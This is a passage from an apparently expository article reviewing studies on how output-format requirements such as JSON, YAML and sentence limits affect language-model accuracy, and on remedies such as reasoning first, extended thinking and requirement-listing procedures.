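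### Where other studies found no loss

Yuan and colleagues report a more reassuring result for GPT-4o, with no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. They tested the model on eight datasets in free text, JSON, XML and YAML, and repeated each test with five personas in the prompt, including a chef and a detective.

The 48 scenarios are 24 combinations of dataset and format, each counted at two thresholds of statistical significance. At the usual 5% threshold, two of the 24 showed an effect, and chance alone would produce about one. YAML raised accuracy at joining the last letters of words from 94.0% to 97.7%. JSON lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 96.5% on object tracking, where seven people repeatedly swap balls and the model has to say who ends up with which.

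GPT-4o answered the same questions in every format, so the comparison is a fair test of whether format affects accuracy. Its weakness is sample size. One dataset has only 40 questions, and a rise in accuracy from 25% to 33% with JSON wasn't significant. On some other datasets GPT-4o scored around 95% in free text, leaving little room to detect a difference between easy and hard questions. The study is good evidence against a large, general loss for GPT-4o with a simple two-field format, but it can't rule out losses of a few points like those Lee and colleagues found in other models.

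Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, argues that the harm from a format requirement depends on how much spare capacity a model has. The main experiment uses 100 hard maths problems and three prompts. The first is a short instruction to think step by step. The second is long and requires JSON with a restatement of the problem, every known value, a plan, and a result and check for each step. The third requires the same content in ordinary prose.

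| Model | Short prompt | Detailed prose | Detailed JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

The prose column is the closest match to the Wingspan rubric, because it covers restating the givens and reporting each step without special notation. Haiku lost 8 points and GPT-4o-mini nearly 9, while Sonnet lost almost nothing. With 100 problems, differences of that size are only suggestive. The further drop from prose to JSON is much larger and isolates the effect of notation fairly well, since both prompts require the same information.

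Haiku's accuracy dropped with JSON mostly because its answers ran out of tokens. The limit was 2,048 tokens, and 49% of its answers hit it. Raising the limit to 8,192 lifted accuracy to 84.0%. GPT-4o-mini never hit the limit and gained almost nothing from a higher one, so its loss must have another cause.

This also explains most of the apparent disagreement about Haiku. Lee and colleagues found no loss for the same model, but they used the higher limit and a format with only two parts. When Fan tried a similarly short JSON format, Haiku scored 90.3%, slightly above the 86.0% it scored in free text in the same batch. GPT-4o-mini's scores fell as the format grew, from 58.3% with one reasoning field to 47.1% with structured steps and 36.3% with the full set of fields.

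The evidence that strong models are safe from format effects is weaker. In a later check of the detailed JSON prompt, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, down from 93% in the original batch. Its scores in the other conditions that Fan rechecked stayed stable. Fan attributes the drop to a change in how the provider ran the model, but it appeared only with the most demanding format, which is also consistent with a format effect.

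Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest model in the study, scored 96.2% on 133 competition problems when it answered in free text and 91.0% when it answered in JSON. Ten answers went from right to wrong in JSON and three from wrong to right, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.09).

None of these three studies tested a sentence limit, which could cause errors by leaving less room for intermediate steps. Lee and colleagues found that 71% of formatted answers were shorter than the free-text versions, and that right answers most often turned wrong when the format made them much shorter or much longer. This is only a correlation, and randomness in the models' output accounts for some of the changes. A model that reasons in a separate draft can also work through the steps there. GPT-5.1 had its reasoning mode on in CL-bench, so the seven-sentence limit probably had little effect on its Wingspan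 plan.

### When writing the state down helps

Some reporting requirements could improve the reasoning. A language model generates each new word from the text so far. If a Wingspan plan already includes "2 eggs and 2 worms", the model needs only one subtraction from each count to update it for the next turn. Without this tally, the model has to work out the counts again from the earlier moves. A tally could therefore help the model plan and help a reader check the result.

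Removing the working can greatly reduce accuracy. When Fan told GPT-4o to return only a number in JSON, it solved 17% of the hard maths problems. Adding a reasoning field raised that to 58.7%. The missing working can't fully explain the low score, though, because GPT-4o-mini lost only about 5 points with the same answer-only prompt.

A template can also improve reasoning that a model would have written anyway. On Lee and colleagues' logic puzzles, which require a model to keep many partial conclusions consistent, GPT-5.4 nano gained between 7 and 14 points when it was asked to use a format but not forced to. The researchers examined 100 puzzles that this model had solved only with a template, and another 100 for Grok 4.1 Fast. Most of the free-text failures were reasoning errors, so the gain didn't come only from easier grading.

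Accuracy also seems to depend on when the model writes the state down. In free text, Nemotron 3 Nano often filled in a table before working through the puzzle's clues, and an early mistake then spread. The JSON format made it reason first, and its accuracy rose by about 8 points. A tally after each turn of a game avoids that problem because the model records a position only after working out the move that leads to it.

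Even so, writing the state down does not guarantee that a model will track it correctly. The models in Sinha and colleagues' running-total experiment wrote it down at every turn and still lost track. With Fan's detailed JSON prompt, which called for the result of every step, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on object tracking was 24 points lower than with ordinary step-by-step prose.

None of these experiments isolates a tally by comparing the same procedure with and without one. Anyone with a procedural test can do so by running each task twice, once with the tally in the prompt and once without, and grading only the content criteria. The same design works for a sentence limit or any other formal requirement. Suppose that 30 of 200 tasks pass only without the requirement and 18 pass only with it. The apparent loss is 12 tasks, or 6 points, with a margin of error of

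1.96 × √(30 + 18) / 200 ≈ 7 points,

so it could be chance. With the same proportions in 1,000 tasks, the margin would be 3 points.

### Reasoning first, formatting afterwards

If a format interferes with the reasoning, the simplest remedy is to separate the two. Lee and colleagues had each model answer in free text, with no mention of a format, and then convert its answer in a second call. Compared with formatting in one pass, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations of open-weight model, task and format, and made it worse in two. On logic puzzles, Qwen3-8B's average loss of 11 points became a gain of 1. The two calls use about twice as many tokens as one pass.

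A few scores rose after the second call, although it was only meant to convert the format. OLMo 3.1 32B scored 8 points higher on the science questions after this call than in its original free text. The call either changed some of the answers or made correct ones easier for the grader to find. A tester who uses this method on a board-game plan should therefore compare the moves before and after conversion.

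Fan asked the model to solve the problem in prose and then restate the solution in JSON, all in a single response. This recovered about 80% of the accuracy Haiku had lost and 87% of what GPT-4o-mini had lost. Under a sentence limit, the prose solution would count against the answer unless a program removed it before grading.

Extended thinking, in which the model writes a long draft before its visible answer, does much the same without a second call. It improved accuracy in 43 of Lee and colleagues' 72 combinations and reduced it in 11, with an average gain of 9.2 points across all 72. The format seems to have little effect on the thinking itself, since at most about 3% of its sentences mentioned formatting. For Opus 4.7, Fan found that extended thinking narrowed the gap between free text and JSON from 5.3 points to 2.3, though neither gap is statistically significant.

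Thinking first keeps the format from interfering with the reasoning, but it doesn't ensure that the model follows the format. GPT-5.1, for example, made many format errors in CL-bench.

### Changing a model's habits

Sometimes a model fails a format requirement because it tends to use a different format. Kimi K2 used a list for the characters in *Vortigern and Rowena* although the system prompt asked for paragraphs, and its tendency to use lists may have made it less likely to follow that instruction. *ReFormBench* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an instruction can change such a tendency and whether the change lasts when the other instructions vary.

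The test starts with a model's answer to a question that specifies no format. If the answer has a bulleted list and no headings, a ban on bullets or a demand for headings goes against the model's habit. The model then answers several versions of the question, each with three formatting requirements in a different combination. A correction to that habit counts only if the model makes it in every version that requires it.

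The October 2026 results cover ten models and 5,000 instructions. Kimi K3 did best. It made a single correction stick 80.2% of the time, two together 63.9% and three together 50.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol managed three together 46.4% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 22.0%. Gao and colleagues left out the easiest instructions, so the rates would probably be higher in ordinary use.

When three requirements were each tested in a separate answer, Qwen3.6-27B met about 89% of them. Multiplying the three chances gives about a 70% chance of meeting all three, but the measured rate was 64.4% when one answer had to meet them all. Most of the shortfall comes from needing three successes at once, and about 6 points come from combining the requirements in one answer.

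A general reminder helps somewhat. Gao and colleagues told a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to identify every requirement, plan a minimal structure, leave out anything unrequested and check its answer before replying. The share of answers that met all three requirements rose from 52.8% to 65.2%. The benchmark doesn't grade content, so an answer could have become neater but less accurate. It also gives the requirements with the question, so it doesn't measure how well a model can revise a finished draft on request.

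### Listing the requirements before answering

The most laborious remedy raised GPT-5.1's score on CL-bench from 22.55% to 28.14%. Zhong and colleagues call its four steps induce (list the requirements), generate, check and repair. Each step is a separate call to the model. In the first step, the model sees ten sample lists from other tasks, which show how detailed its own list should be. In the check step, it marks each requirement as satisfied, partly satisfied or violated, and gives a reason.

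For the Wingspan task, a good list of requirements would include the limit of five to seven sentences and the ban on lists. There would be no reason to include the set restatement, which appears only in the rubric. The revised plan could therefore score zero for omitting it, even if the plan were better in every way that matters to the beginner.

Zhong and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the procedure to find out which ones mattered:

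| What GPT-5.1 did | Tasks passed | Criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| Answered directly | 22.55% | 76.01% |
| Listed, then answered | 26.09% | 79.10% |
| Listed, answered, checked and repaired | 28.14% | 81.13% |
| Answered, checked and repaired, with no list | 24.32% | 77.44% |
| Answered first, then listed, checked and repaired | 23.67% | 70.67% |
| Answered with a list from another task | 19.80% | 66.55% |
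| Full procedure with a list from another task | 22.00% | 66.55% |
| Full procedure with one general list for all tasks | 24.00% | 74.76% |

The list alone provides 63% of the gain. Using another task's list lowered the score, which shows that the list's content affects the model's answers. But that control is somewhat weak, because a list for the wrong task gives the model the wrong instructions. The general list is a fairer comparison, and it produced only about a quarter of the gain.

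The order matters as well. When the model answered before making its list, most of the gain disappeared. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the first draft fixes the structure of the answer and that later repairs can't fully reorganize it. The sharp fall in criteria met suggests that the late repairs also broke things that had been right. (The identical figure of 66.55% in two rows, next to different pass rates, may be a copying error.)

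The procedure also raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 16.14% to 22.31% and Qwen3.5-27B's from 14.14% to 19.42%. But it uses many more tokens. GPT-5.1 averaged 18,900 tokens per task when it answered directly, 56,100 with the list and 91,600 with all four steps. The list added about 10,500 tokens for each point gained, and checking and repair added about 17,300.

### Listed but not carried out

GPT-5.1's list had covered 83% of the criteria that it still failed after the full procedure. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the main remaining problem is carrying out known requirements. Judging by their other figures, that conclusion looks too strong, because "covered" includes criteria that the list covered only in part.

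This table shows how often the model met criteria at each level of coverage. The last column gives the share of criteria multiplied by the failure rate, as a share of all remaining failures.

| How well the list covered the criterion | Share of criteria | Criteria met | Share of remaining failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully | 60.8% | 88.8% | 37% |
| Partly | 33.4% | 75.2% | 46% |
| Not at all | 5.3% | 48.7% | 15% |
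| The list contradicted it | 0.5% | 25.4% | 2% |

The first two rows add up to the reported 83%, but more than half of those failures involve a criterion that the list only partly covered. If the list for the event log omits the exact warning label, a model that leaves out the label hasn't skipped a listed requirement. Only about 37% of the remaining failures clearly involve a requirement that the model fully listed but didn't carry out.

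More checking should help with those failures, but the partly covered criteria need a more exact list. Copying labels, limits and exceptions word for word from the prompt is worth trying.

### Grading only the first draft

CL-bench grades a model's answer to a single request, so a failure doesn't show that the model would also have failed with more preparation. The first attempt is still the right thing to grade for a chatbot whose answers go straight to users, but a company that runs every answer through a list and a check before using it should test that whole process.

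Letting a model revise its draft wouldn't be a good substitute for letting it prepare before it writes. GPT-5.1 scored 23.02% when it only repaired its draft, hardly better than its score without repairs. To measure what a model can do with more effort, evaluators must allow that preparation. They must also report the extra calls and tokens along with the score.

Scores are also comparable only if the models follow the same procedure. GPT-5.1 leads Gemini 3 Pro by 6.4 points when both answer directly and by 5.8 points when both use the four steps. But if only Gemini uses them, it scores 22.31% to GPT-5.1's 22.55%, which makes the two models look equally good.
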